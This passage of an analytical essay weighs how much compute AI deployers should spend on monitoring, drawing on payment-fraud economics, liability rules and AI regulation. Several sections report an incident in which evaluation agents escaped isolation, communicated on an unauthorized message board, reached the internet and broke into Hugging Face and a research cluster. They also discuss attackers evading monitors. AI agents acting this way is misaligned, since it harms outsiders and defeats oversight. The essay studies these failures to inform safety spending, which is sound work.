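An incident rate is much easier to estimate when incidents are common. An issuer that handles 100 million debit payments a year, with one in 930 fraudulent, sees about 107,500 frauds, and chance alone would change that count by less than 1% from one year to the next. A laboratory that has had one serious incident in a year can barely estimate its underlying rate. If incidents occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 40 years to more than five a year. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower, and moving from one to the other changes the best overhead in the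 worked example by 27 percentage points.

AI failures are also more likely to happen together. A thief with a stolen card number can rob one account, but a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them, and hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts that would each do $1,000 of damage, and a monitor has 90% recall. If its errors are independent, the damage will almost certainly be between $70,000 and $130,000. If the attempts all use the same method and the monitor catches either all or none of them, there is a 90% chance of no damage and a 10% chance of $1 million. The expected damage is $100,000 in both cases. A large company can treat the two cases as equal, but a small one that can't survive a $1 million loss should pay more to avoid the second.

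Gordon and Loeb exclude from their model any single investment that protects several assets with correlated risks. They also assume that a firm cares only about average outcomes, which they say is unrealistic for a catastrophic loss. A risk-averse firm should spend more than their formula gives, and how much more depends on how risk-averse it is.

Attackers adapt in both fields, which sometimes helps the defender because a well-protected target may deter them. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) builds on an earlier model by Matsuura in which security spending reduces the number of attacks as well as their success rate. If a monitor stops 60 of 100 attempts, 40 succeed, but if its reputation also halves the number of attempts, only 20 succeed. When deterrence is strong enough, Matsuura's model justifies heavy spending even on the very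 vulnerable assets that Gordon and Loeb's second family would leave unprotected. AI deployers can hope for some deterrence with human users, who risk losing their accounts, but they have much less reason to expect it with an agent that is misbehaving because of a flaw in its training.

The attackers who remain look for ways around the monitor. If they learn to evade half of what it used to catch, R falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and when H equals C, the best overhead falls from 14.4% to 11%. It falls because running more of a monitor that attackers have learned to evade is a poor use of money. The deployer should retrain or replace the monitor instead. Payment firms do this regularly, but an AI deployer may not find out that anyone got past its monitor.

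Payment budgets are hard to compare with the 37% bound because the bound applies to the loss a firm would suffer without controls, while the payment figures are measured against the losses that remain. American debit issuers spend $1.17 on prevention per dollar of their own remaining fraud losses. If their controls stop 70% of attempted fraud, as British banks estimate for theirs, that is about 35 cents per dollar of attempted fraud, just under the bound. But this calculation combines figures from two countries and leaves out the cost of monitoring during authorization. Even if issuers had found the right budget, an AI deployer could not copy it without knowing its own H.

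### When expected harm is a guess

Most of H may come from events that have never happened. Suppose a deployer spends $1 million a year on compute and has a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs $1 million. It also faces possible incidents of $10 million, $100 million and so on, up to $100 billion. How much these larger incidents add to H depends on how quickly their probability falls as their cost rises.

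| Each tenfold larger incident is | Expected harm per year | Best overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times rarer | $0.2 million | 6% |
| 10 times rarer | $0.6 million | 12% |
| 5 times rarer | $6.3 million | 24% |

Experience will hardly help the deployer choose between the three rows, because they are the same for $1 million incidents, the only kind it is likely to see. Even if the last row is correct, there is a 78% chance that ten years will pass without an incident of $10 million or more. Half of that row's $6.3 million expected harm comes from the $100 billion incident, which has about one chance in 31,000 of happening in any year. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because rare, extreme events contribute so much of the average. Adding a $1 trillion incident to the last row, with the same pattern of probabilities, would double the expected harm and raise the best overhead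 to 27%.

The logarithm in the formula limits the effect of a bad guess about expected harm. Expected harm in the last row is 32 times that in the first, but the best overhead is only about four times as high.

Underestimating H also costs more than overestimating it. In the worked example, a deployer that estimates H at a tenth of its true value loses an extra 33% of C, mostly through harm worth preventing, while one that estimates H at ten times its true value loses an extra 7% of C in unnecessary monitoring. These figures are the same for any H large enough that even the low estimate justifies some monitoring. A deployer that is unsure should therefore lean towards the higher estimate.

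A deployer should also set its budget from the average expected harm across the rows of the table, rather than average the rows' budgets. If it thinks the three rows are equally likely, the average expected harm is $2.4 million and the best overhead is 19%. This is higher than both the middle row's overhead of 12% and the three rows' average of 14%, because the worst row accounts for so much of the expected harm.

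At some point, though, more monitoring barely helps. If H is 1,000 times C, the best overhead is 49%, but the monitor still misses 10% of the harm, which is 100 times the cost of all the compute. Doubling the monitoring budget would remove almost none of the missed harm. A deployer that believes such an estimate should look for a better kind of monitor, give the model less power to do damage, or not run it.

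### Fixed safety floors

The alternative is to choose a minimum level of safety and meet it as cheaply as possible. With the same recall curve, the overhead needed for a required recall r is:

m = −(1/k) × ln(1 − r ÷ R)

H doesn't appear in this formula, which is its main attraction. The deployer needs to know only how its monitors perform.

| Required recall | Overhead | Expected harm at which the marginal rule gives the same overhead |
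|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 12.5% of C |
| 80% | 11% | 50% of C |
| 85% | 14% | Equal to C |
| 89% | 22% | 5 times C |
| 90% or more | Impossible | None |

But whoever sets the recall floor is making a judgement about harm, even if they don't write it down. A deployer that insists on 89% recall is spending as if expected harm were five times C, the cost of its compute. If expected harm only equals C, going from 85% to 89% recall costs another 8% of C and prevents harm worth 4% of C.

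A deployer can set a maximum risk, such as one successful attack in 20 years, instead of a minimum recall. This is closer to what people care about, but it requires estimating how often attackers will try, which is part of the estimate that the recall floor avoided. If attackers make one serious attempt a year, the deployer needs 95% recall. If they make one every ten years, 50% is enough. In the worked example, 95% recall is not achievable at any monitoring budget, so a deployer facing yearly attempts would have to reduce the number of attempts or limit what a successful attacker could do.

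*The Oversight Game* (2025) works out a strict version of this idea for an agent that can ask for help and a person who can choose to oversee it. The paper rules out every joint policy that has any chance of executing an unsafe action, then picks the remaining policy with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing. This works if a safe policy exists and the overseer can recognize unsafe actions. Real monitors always miss something, so often the only way to get the risk to zero is to stop the agent from acting.

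AI companies use floors in practice, but the published ones tend to rely on judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For "Critical" capability, the same condition applies during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers "systemic risks", which Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in one incident. That definition sets the size of the event but not the probability OpenAI would accept, and a deployer needs both to calculate a budget.

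The best argument for a floor is that it is harder to weaken than the marginal rule. Under that rule, a lower estimate of harm means a smaller budget, and a company under pressure to launch a product can easily persuade itself to lower its estimate of a harm that nobody has ever seen. If the company has instead promised 85% recall on an agreed test, outsiders can check whether it kept the promise. A floor also suits harms that no compensation could make up for, because many people would reject a calculation that weighs lives against compute.

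A badly designed floor is easy to meet without improving safety. A monitor that flags every session has 100% recall, so a floor also needs a limit on false positives. A company can tune its monitor to the agreed test and become no better at catching new attacks. It may also stop at the minimum when more spending would be worthwhile. Kanai and Matsuura study this problem in a planned Japanese rating system for companies' cybersecurity, which runs from three stars to five. In their simulations, overly generous subsidies for reaching three stars weakened the incentive to go on to four, so companies stayed at three. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap". The simulations concern subsidies for a voluntary rating, so they don't show that a mandatory minimum would have the same effect.

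A deployer can use both rules by setting a spending floor for the few harms that could be catastrophic, then applying the marginal rule to everything else and to any spending above the floor. There is little reason to set a floor for the coding agent's $5 million outage, because the agent's owner can estimate its cost, survive it and pay for the damage.

### Restricting the model instead

Money spent on monitoring could instead go towards making harm less likely in the first place. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can't reduce the number of threats, but they mention an exception. If every employee with access to some information is a possible threat, the firm can reduce the number of threats by giving fewer employees access. Deployers can likewise give fewer AI agents access.

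The coding agent in the earlier example uses $100,000 of compute a month and has an expected harm of $100,000. Suppose that removing its ability to change the production database would cut expected harm by 80% but cost $10,000 a month in engineers' time.

| Choice | Cost of restriction | Best monitoring budget | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
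| Monitoring only | $0 | $14,400 | $15,000 | $29,400 |
| Restriction only | $10,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | $10,000 | $6,400 | $7,000 | $23,400 |

The owner should do both and cut the monitoring overhead from 14% to 6%. Without monitoring, the restriction would be worth up to $80,000 a month. With the best monitoring, it is worth only about $16,000 a month, because the monitor would have caught much of the same harm. A deployer that evaluates each safeguard separately will therefore overestimate what the two achieve together. The table assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching the harm that remains, but the monitor will do worse if the restriction removes the easy cases and leaves the subtle ones.

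Restrictions can be far more expensive than this. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if their work involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. In August 2026, many workloads involving its Astra model had yet to move to more isolated systems. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. If isolation delays a project by a month, a 20% monitoring overhead may seem small in comparison.

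Isolation may still work when the monitor fails, which more monitoring can't guarantee. A second monitor that reads the same transcript might be fooled by the same trick. OpenAI designed its network controls so that an agent can't reach the internet just by breaking into one workload or service. But isolation can fail too, as it did when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from theirs, so a deployer still needs monitors. OpenAI now uses sandboxes during research, and it uses alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use.

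Deployers could also use this compute for research on better safeguards. In the frontier example, with $500 million of expected harm a month, raising the overhead from 26% to 36% would cost $5 million a month and prevent about $2 million of harm. Research that raised the maximum recall from 90% to 95% would prevent another $25 million of harm a month. But research might fail, and it protects nobody until it is finished, so it can't replace monitoring of models that are already running.

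*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how an AI company should divide its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. In its baseline case with a small budget for customer services, the company should take compute for extra safety research from customers if it could quickly put freed compute back into serving them. This answer can reverse if, for example, services are worth more or safety research is less productive. The paper also cites an Anthropic estimate, based on rough labels covering a single week, that about 6% of research compute went to safety.

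The cost of monitoring depends on how the compute would otherwise be used. A deployer whose chips are idle at night can review finished sessions then for little more than the price of electricity. If the chips are full and customers are waiting, the cost includes lost sales, so the best monitoring budget is smaller. Monitors that block harm in real time have to run even when demand is high, so they will usually cost more than the same amount of compute spent on later review.

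## Why deployers may spend too little

In the worked example, the best overhead was 14.4% for a deployer that counts all the harm, including harm to people it has no dealings with. A deployer that considers only its own finances will choose a lower overhead.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose the deployer bears a share s of the harm and outsiders bear the rest. It then weighs sH instead of H, and its preferred overhead is:

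m = (1/k) × ln(kRsH ÷ C)

A deployer that bears a share s of the harm chooses an overhead that is (1/k) × ln(1/s) below the best overhead for everyone. With k = 20, a deployer that bears a tenth of the harm spends 11.5 percentage points too little. The gap is the same for any harm large enough that the deployer still spends something on monitoring. The table uses the same deployer as before, with $1 million of compute and $1 million of expected harm.

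| Share of harm the deployer bears | Overhead it chooses | Recall | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.4% | 85% | $294,000 |
| 50% | 11% | 80% | $310,000 |
| 25% | 7.5% | 70% | $375,000 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 40% | $629,000 |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | $1,000,000 |

A deployer that bears half the harm chooses nearly the right monitoring budget. Losses become serious when its share falls to a tenth or less, so a liability rule could achieve most of its benefit without making the deployer pay for all the harm.

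The Hugging Face break-in is a real case of harm to outsiders. OpenAI's agents also got into an account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on the company's own products or its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

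OpenAI bore some of the harm itself. The agents took control of one of its research clusters, and the company then paid for a long investigation and delayed its training runs. Nobody has published enough to calculate OpenAI's share of the total harm.

Damage to its reputation also increases the share of the harm that a deployer bears, because customers and staff may leave after a scandal. But this happens only if people can trace the harm to the company. Investigators traced the Hugging Face break-in within days, but they might never learn that a chatbot had helped somebody make a weapon.

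For the largest harms, a company's value limits the share of the damage it can pay for. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, a court can't make it pay for more than a tenth of the damage, even if it holds the company fully liable. That puts the company in the fourth row of the table.

Amodei gives the example of companies that make DNA to order. In January 2026, he wrote that no federal rule required those in the United States to check orders for pathogens. In a study by MIT researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. The researchers had disguised the sequence, so the result shows that screening was weak but not necessarily absent. It also doesn't show that suppliers screened poorly to save money, though a supplier that screens poorly would bear very little of the harm from an epidemic.

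### Gaps in OpenAI's coverage

Before August 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on employees' use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor some other work that involved tools. The monitors covered many of those runs and a large majority of the work done by internal coding agents.

They did not run on ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the break-in. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI, the evaluation also lacked the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. These use very little compute, and in a later test, adding them cut a model's rate of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

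In hindsight, OpenAI protected this work too little. There is much less evidence that it did so to save compute, because its account doesn't give cost as a reason. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, which explains why it would remove a filter that blocks hacking. But that doesn't explain why it left out a monitor that only reads transcripts and raises alerts, since such a monitor doesn't change what the agent can do. Staff may have thought an internal test was less dangerous than a product with millions of users.

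Some of the failures had little to do with compute. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident. The people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the evaluations resumed once the team rebuilt the service.

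Another monitor would have helped only if someone had acted on its alert. OpenAI's plans now include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules take staff time and cause delays, but they don't require more compute.

### The competitive dilemma

Anthropic pays for its weapons classifiers voluntarily. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they cost close to 5% of inference for some models, which cuts into the company's margins. Some other companies had similar classifiers, which they were not required to keep, and others had none. Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can lower its costs by removing its classifiers, though all would be better off if none did. He also called the problem a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the business.

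These two problems differ in who would want a rule against dropping classifiers. Suppose two companies each spend $5 million a year on classifiers. If either one drops them, the resulting incidents damage trust in the whole industry and cost each company $3 million.

| | Change in company A's profit | Change in company B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep classifiers | $0 | $0 |
| Only A drops them | +$2 million | −$3 million |
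| Both drop them | −$1 million | −$1 million |

Each company gains by dropping its classifiers, whatever the other does, but if both drop them, both end up worse off. Both should therefore welcome a rule that requires them to keep their classifiers. If the damage to each company were $2 million instead of $3 million, each would gain $1 million when both dropped their classifiers, and only outsiders would want the rule. Nobody has measured how much an incident at one AI company hurts the others, so it isn't clear which case is closer to the truth.

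Companies probably have little temptation to drop classifiers so they can cut prices. If a company spends half its revenue on inference, and 5% of that on classifiers, the classifiers cost 2.5% of revenue. Dropping them would let the company lower its prices by 2.5%, but few customers would switch for that when Moonshot's two models in the earlier example differ more than threefold in price per input token.

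Profit is a stronger motive for underspending. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI barely broke even on GPT-5 after operating costs such as salaries and marketing, and probably lost money after sharing revenue with Microsoft. Neither estimate includes research and development costs. With margins that thin, spending 2.5% of revenue on monitoring could decide whether a model makes money.

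Classifiers have become cheaper, which also weakens this motive. At an overhead of 1%, the same company would save about 0.5% of its revenue by dropping them and would take on a large risk to its reputation. The dilemma is more serious for monitoring agents, where a company with an overhead like OpenAI's 20% could save much more.

Amodei was describing a possibility and didn't name a company that had removed its classifiers. The events of August 2026 are only indirect evidence. The Next Web reported that OpenAI slowed some of its training, while Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic didn't cut its monitoring, but its response shows that a company can't count on its closest rival to slow down with it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine and said market pressure would partly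 determine how long it lasted.

### Who pays for monitoring

OpenAI has said that customers won't pay for its new monitoring. That gives customers one less reason to object, but it leaves the whole cost with a company that doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. OpenAI can also change its mind. Outsiders would find the statement hard to check, because it covers monitoring of internal research, and customers help pay for that monitoring anyway whenever their fees fund research.

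A company that monitors more than its rivals has to pay most of the extra cost out of its own margin, because customers can go elsewhere if it raises prices. If every company had to meet the same monitoring standard, all their costs would rise, and customers would probably pay a larger share of the increase. The requirement would therefore make monitoring easier to afford, even for a company that already wanted to do it.

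### Scarce chips and slower answers

A laboratory may have the money for monitoring but not the chips. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead makes a ten-week job take twelve weeks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in an August 2026 interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems.

When chips become free, other projects can usually use them immediately. In August, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% and the compute allocated to other models rose 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This suggests that other teams had work waiting, though the percentages have different bases and so don't show how much of the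 freed capacity OpenAI reused.

A company should use its chips for research when they do more good there, so scarcity alone doesn't mean that it spends too little on monitoring. But the company is biased toward research because it keeps much of the gain from a better model, while much of the gain from monitoring goes to outsiders. A research team that loses chips will also complain, and nobody in the discussion represents the next outsider in Hugging Face's position.

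Delay has a similar effect. If a monitor takes half a second to approve each of an agent's 100 steps, every user waits an extra 50 seconds per session, although almost none of those sessions is harmful. Stopping a harmless task is worse than delaying it. *GPT-6 pricing*, a guide from CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, describes how this happens with Astra. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a flagged user gets a prompt to review the task. When a firm calls the model from its own software, the task can stop, and the guide reports that OpenAI concedes this sometimes happens to harmless work. A firm whose overnight job was stopped has a reason to try a supplier with looser checks. The guide gives no rate, so it is evidence that harmless work is sometimes stopped, but not that this is a large problem.

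### Benefits that nobody sees

When a monitor deters an attack, or a year passes without a serious incident, the company has no record of what would have happened without the monitor. Suppose monitoring lowers the chance of a serious incident from 10% a year to 5%. The chance of five years without an incident is then 77% with monitoring and 59% without it. A manager who cancels the monitoring will therefore probably look right for five years, and may have changed jobs by the time an incident happens.

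Payment firms have less of this problem because fraud is common. A firm that cuts its fraud controls sees chargebacks rise within weeks.

If deployers spend too little on monitoring because its benefits are invisible, their spending should jump after a visible failure. OpenAI committed significantly more compute to monitoring after the break-in and expanded coverage to the work it had left out. The models' hacking ability had already been growing for some time, which suggests that the incident raised the budget more than the underlying risk did. But this inference is only moderately strong, because Astra's possible hacking abilities would have justified a larger budget on their own.

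The increase has also lasted beyond the first weeks. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the safety report for the released model, notes that OpenAI is monitoring broadly for misalignment, including in its internal use, and that the company says this takes substantial compute. The same safety report found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives OpenAI another reason to spend more, independent of the break-in.

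### When a supplier and its customer share the risk

Many deployers build on a model that another company supplies. Suppose an incident would cause $1 million in expected harm, of which the supplier would bear 30%, the deployer 30%, and outsiders 40%. A $400,000 monitor would prevent it. The two firms would save $600,000 between them, so they should buy the monitor even if they ignore the harm to outsiders. But either firm acting alone would pay $400,000 to save $300,000, so neither will buy it unless they agree to share the cost.

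The two firms also know different things. The supplier has access to the activations and can see an attack that hits many customers at once. The customer knows what the agent is supposed to be doing and which records it may open. Each can easily assume the other is watching for a particular harm.

Privacy terms can widen the gap. Some business customers require zero data retention, which means the supplier discards their data right after processing it. The supplier then can't review transcripts later, and the customer has no activations to probe. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a preview of Private Safety Processing, which is meant to let OpenAI monitor for risky activity while customers keep zero retention. OpenAI evidently thinks it can sell monitoring to these customers if it solves the privacy problem, so customer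 demand may not always work against safety.

### What happened when payment liability moved

If deployers spend too little because others bear the harm, making them bear more of it should change what they do. The payments industry provides three tests of this.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, compared British and American banks. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was wrong. British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security than American ones and suffered more fraud. Anderson argued that British staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

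On this account, liability led banks to spend their money better without leading them to spend more. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers two countries that differed in many other ways. But it is a reason to be careful about judging AI companies by their monitoring overhead. A deployer that loses nothing when a monitor fails could have a monitoring overhead of 20% and still ignore the alerts.

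The chip-card liability shift is better evidence. Before October 2015, the issuer usually paid when somebody used a counterfeit card in an American shop. The card networks then changed their rules so that the loss fell on the merchant's side if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. Visa counted fewer than 400,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards just before the change and more than 3 million by the end of 2018. Counterfeit fraud at the merchants that had upgraded fell by about three quarters. Fuel stations had a later deadline, extended to April 2021, and many upgraded later.

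No law required merchants to buy the terminals, and the timing closely matches the change in liability, which is strong evidence that liability can influence investment. Fuel stations may have taken longer partly because replacing a pump costs more than replacing a shop terminal. The case is much weaker evidence that liability reduces total harm. According to the Federal Reserve, fraud with the card present fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, probably in part because some thieves moved online. People who misuse AI could also move to a supplier with weaker monitoring, or download an open-weight model and run it without monitoring.

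The newest test is a British rule that, since 7 October 2024, has required banks to refund most people who were deceived into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Under the earlier voluntary code, the victim's bank usually paid most of the refund, so the receiving bank had little reason to look for fraudsters among its account holders.

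The rule clearly helped victims. In its early months, banks returned nearly 90% of the money lost in the claims it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Its effect on fraud is much less certain. UK Finance reported that cases of this kind of fraud fell 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but losses rose 12%. Cases had already been falling before the rule took effect, and neither figure measures what banks spent on detection.

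The British rule may still be the best model for AI suppliers and their customers, because it divides the loss between the two firms that could have prevented it. In the table at the start, a deployer that bears half the harm chooses an overhead of 11%, not far below the best level. But responsibility would be hard to prove. A bank can see which account received a stolen payment, while a court would have to decide which firm's monitor should have caught an AI incident, and the transcript may no longer exist.

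### What insurers ask for

Insurers that cover incidents have a reason to ask how their customers prevent them, but so far some have preferred to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A deployer whose policy has such a clause bears more of its own losses, so it has more reason to monitor.

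Other insurers sell cover with conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to the AIUC-1 standard, which involves independent audits and repeated testing with simulated attacks. These conditions concern how well the safeguards work, and don't require deployers to use a set share of compute for monitoring.

Insurance without conditions would make underspending worse, because the deployer would pay the same premium whether or not it monitored. Even an insurer that checks the deployer's monitoring carefully will care mainly about ordinary incidents. If a policy pays up to $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $50 million outage as in a $500 billion catastrophe, so it has no reason to pay extra for a monitor that only makes the catastrophe smaller.

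### Overspending on false alarms

A deployer can also monitor too aggressively, especially just after a publicized incident. It bears only part of the damage from a missed harm, but it may bear an even smaller part of the damage from a false alarm.

Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless request costs $10 in total, mostly in the user's lost time, and that missing a harmful one costs $990. By the threshold rule for payments, the deployer should block a request when the probability of harm is above 1%. Now suppose that the deployer bears only $1 of the $10 and half of the $990. Its own threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 495), or about 0.2%, so it also blocks requests with a probability of harm between 0.2% and 1%, which it should allow. Users bear most of the cost when these requests are harmless, such as a biologist's legitimate question.

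A deployer whose monitor raises frequent false alarms may still be spending too little on monitoring. A cheap monitor with a very low threshold catches most harm but blocks many innocent users, while a better monitor would catch as much and block fewer of them. If the mistakes mostly harm users rather than the deployer, the deployer has little reason to pay for the better monitor.

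## What regulators and courts expect

A law can make deployers take account of harm to outsiders by prescribing a process, requiring a result, or making the deployer pay for the harm. A rule that every card payment must pass through fraud software prescribes a process. A limit on a firm's fraud rate requires a result and leaves the method to the firm. A refund rule only determines who pays after fraud occurs. Payment firms are subject to all three kinds of rule, while AI law so far relies mostly on prescribing processes.

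### Fraud-rate limits in European payments

Under standards that took effect in September 2019, European banks and payment companies must monitor transactions for fraud. Their software has to consider at least the amount, known fraud patterns, lists of stolen credentials and signs of malware. The standards also normally require online buyers to prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a phone. A firm may skip this step for payments that its software rates as low-risk, but only up to an amount that depends on the firm's fraud rate.

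| Firm's fraud rate on online card payments | Largest payment that can skip the extra step |
|---|---|
| 13 basis points or less | €100 |
| 6 basis points or less | €250 |
| 1 basis point or less | €500 |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type. For bank transfers, the limits are stricter, ranging from 1.5 basis points down to 0.5. A firm that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row loses the exemption at that level until its rate falls back within the limit.

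The reward for reducing fraud can be much larger than the fraud losses avoided. Suppose a payment company handles €1 billion a year of online card payments between €100 and €250, with a fraud rate of 7 basis points. At that rate it has to authenticate all these buyers, and 2% of them give up. Cutting fraud to 6 basis points saves €100,000 a year and lets low-risk buyers skip authentication. That could recover up to €20 million of sales, worth €4 million to merchants at a 20% margin.

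The steps are crude, since a firm with a fraud rate of 5 basis points gains nothing under this rule by cutting it to 2. But the rule rewards firms for stopping fraud without telling them how much to spend. It works because cardholders report most frauds, so a firm can't lower its reported fraud rate much by looking less carefully. An AI deployer could lower its reported incident rate that way, because it may be the only one that knows about an incident.

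EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the current law. Under that deal, a payment firm that fails to set up suitable fraud prevention would have to cover its customers' losses.

### Dispute limits at the card networks

Card networks set limits on results too. Visa divides a merchant's total number of reported frauds and disputes by its number of settled online payments. Since April 2026, the limit in the United States, Canada and Europe has been 1.5%, and it applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 cases a month. If a merchant exceeds the limit, Visa charges its acquirer $8 per case, which the acquirer usually passes on to the merchant.

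A shop with 100,000 payments and 1,490 cases in a month pays nothing, while one with 1,510 cases pays $12,080. A shop near the limit therefore has a strong reason to prevent 20 more cases, but a shop with 500 cases has no reason beyond its own losses. A shop can also refund unhappy customers before they open a dispute, which lowers its ratio of cases to payments without stopping any fraud.

### Money-laundering reports

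American rules against money laundering rely much more on process. Banks must monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days. They risk large fines for failing to report but seldom face a penalty for filing an unhelpful report.

As a result, banks file a large number of reports. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports the previous year. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. If that rate held across all 19, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The reports are probably worth more than the follow-up rate suggests, because the banks want lighter rules and investigators may find an old report useful without contacting the bank that filed it.

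The economist Előd Takáts explained banks' excessive reporting with a model of "crying wolf". If a regulator fines banks only for missed cases, each bank protects itself by reporting more, and the important reports become harder to find. The same could happen with AI incidents if a law punished deployers for every missed report and set no standard for what was worth reporting.

One advantage of process rules is that regulators can enforce them before anyone has proved a particular harm. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that its automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Managers had also followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which kept budgets from rising even as the bank's profits and risks grew. No rule set the share of revenue that TD Bank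 had to spend on monitoring, but prosecutors could show that nobody was checking whole types of transaction, which is much easier than showing that a budget was too small.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "deployer" narrowly, for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A laboratory that sells access to its own system is a "provider". A deployer that puts its own brand on a supplier's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

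The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and assign competent people to oversee it. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities.

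The provider must have a plan to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. It must normally report serious incidents within 15 days. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, though the Act requires only an "appropriate" level.

Monitoring in this sense doesn't have to involve another model. A firm whose software ranks job applicants might comply by having trained staff check its logs for errors. The coding agent in the earlier example, which can change production systems and for which the best overhead was 14%, would usually fall outside the high-risk categories, in which case its owner would have no duty under these provisions to monitor it.

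Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until August 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she wouldn't want the extra time spent on stricter monitoring rules.

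The rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, kept their original dates. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

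A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release and giving suitable outside evaluators access to them. The code lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. It also requires each company to define in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, with a safety margin. That could lead a company to set a detection target for its monitors, but the company chooses the target.

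### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks.

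Since each company writes its own framework, SB 53 mostly enforces companies' own promises. A company that promised to monitor 95% of its agents' work and monitored 60% would break the law, but it might not if it had promised only "appropriate monitoring". The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, although the public and the state can at least read what they wrote.

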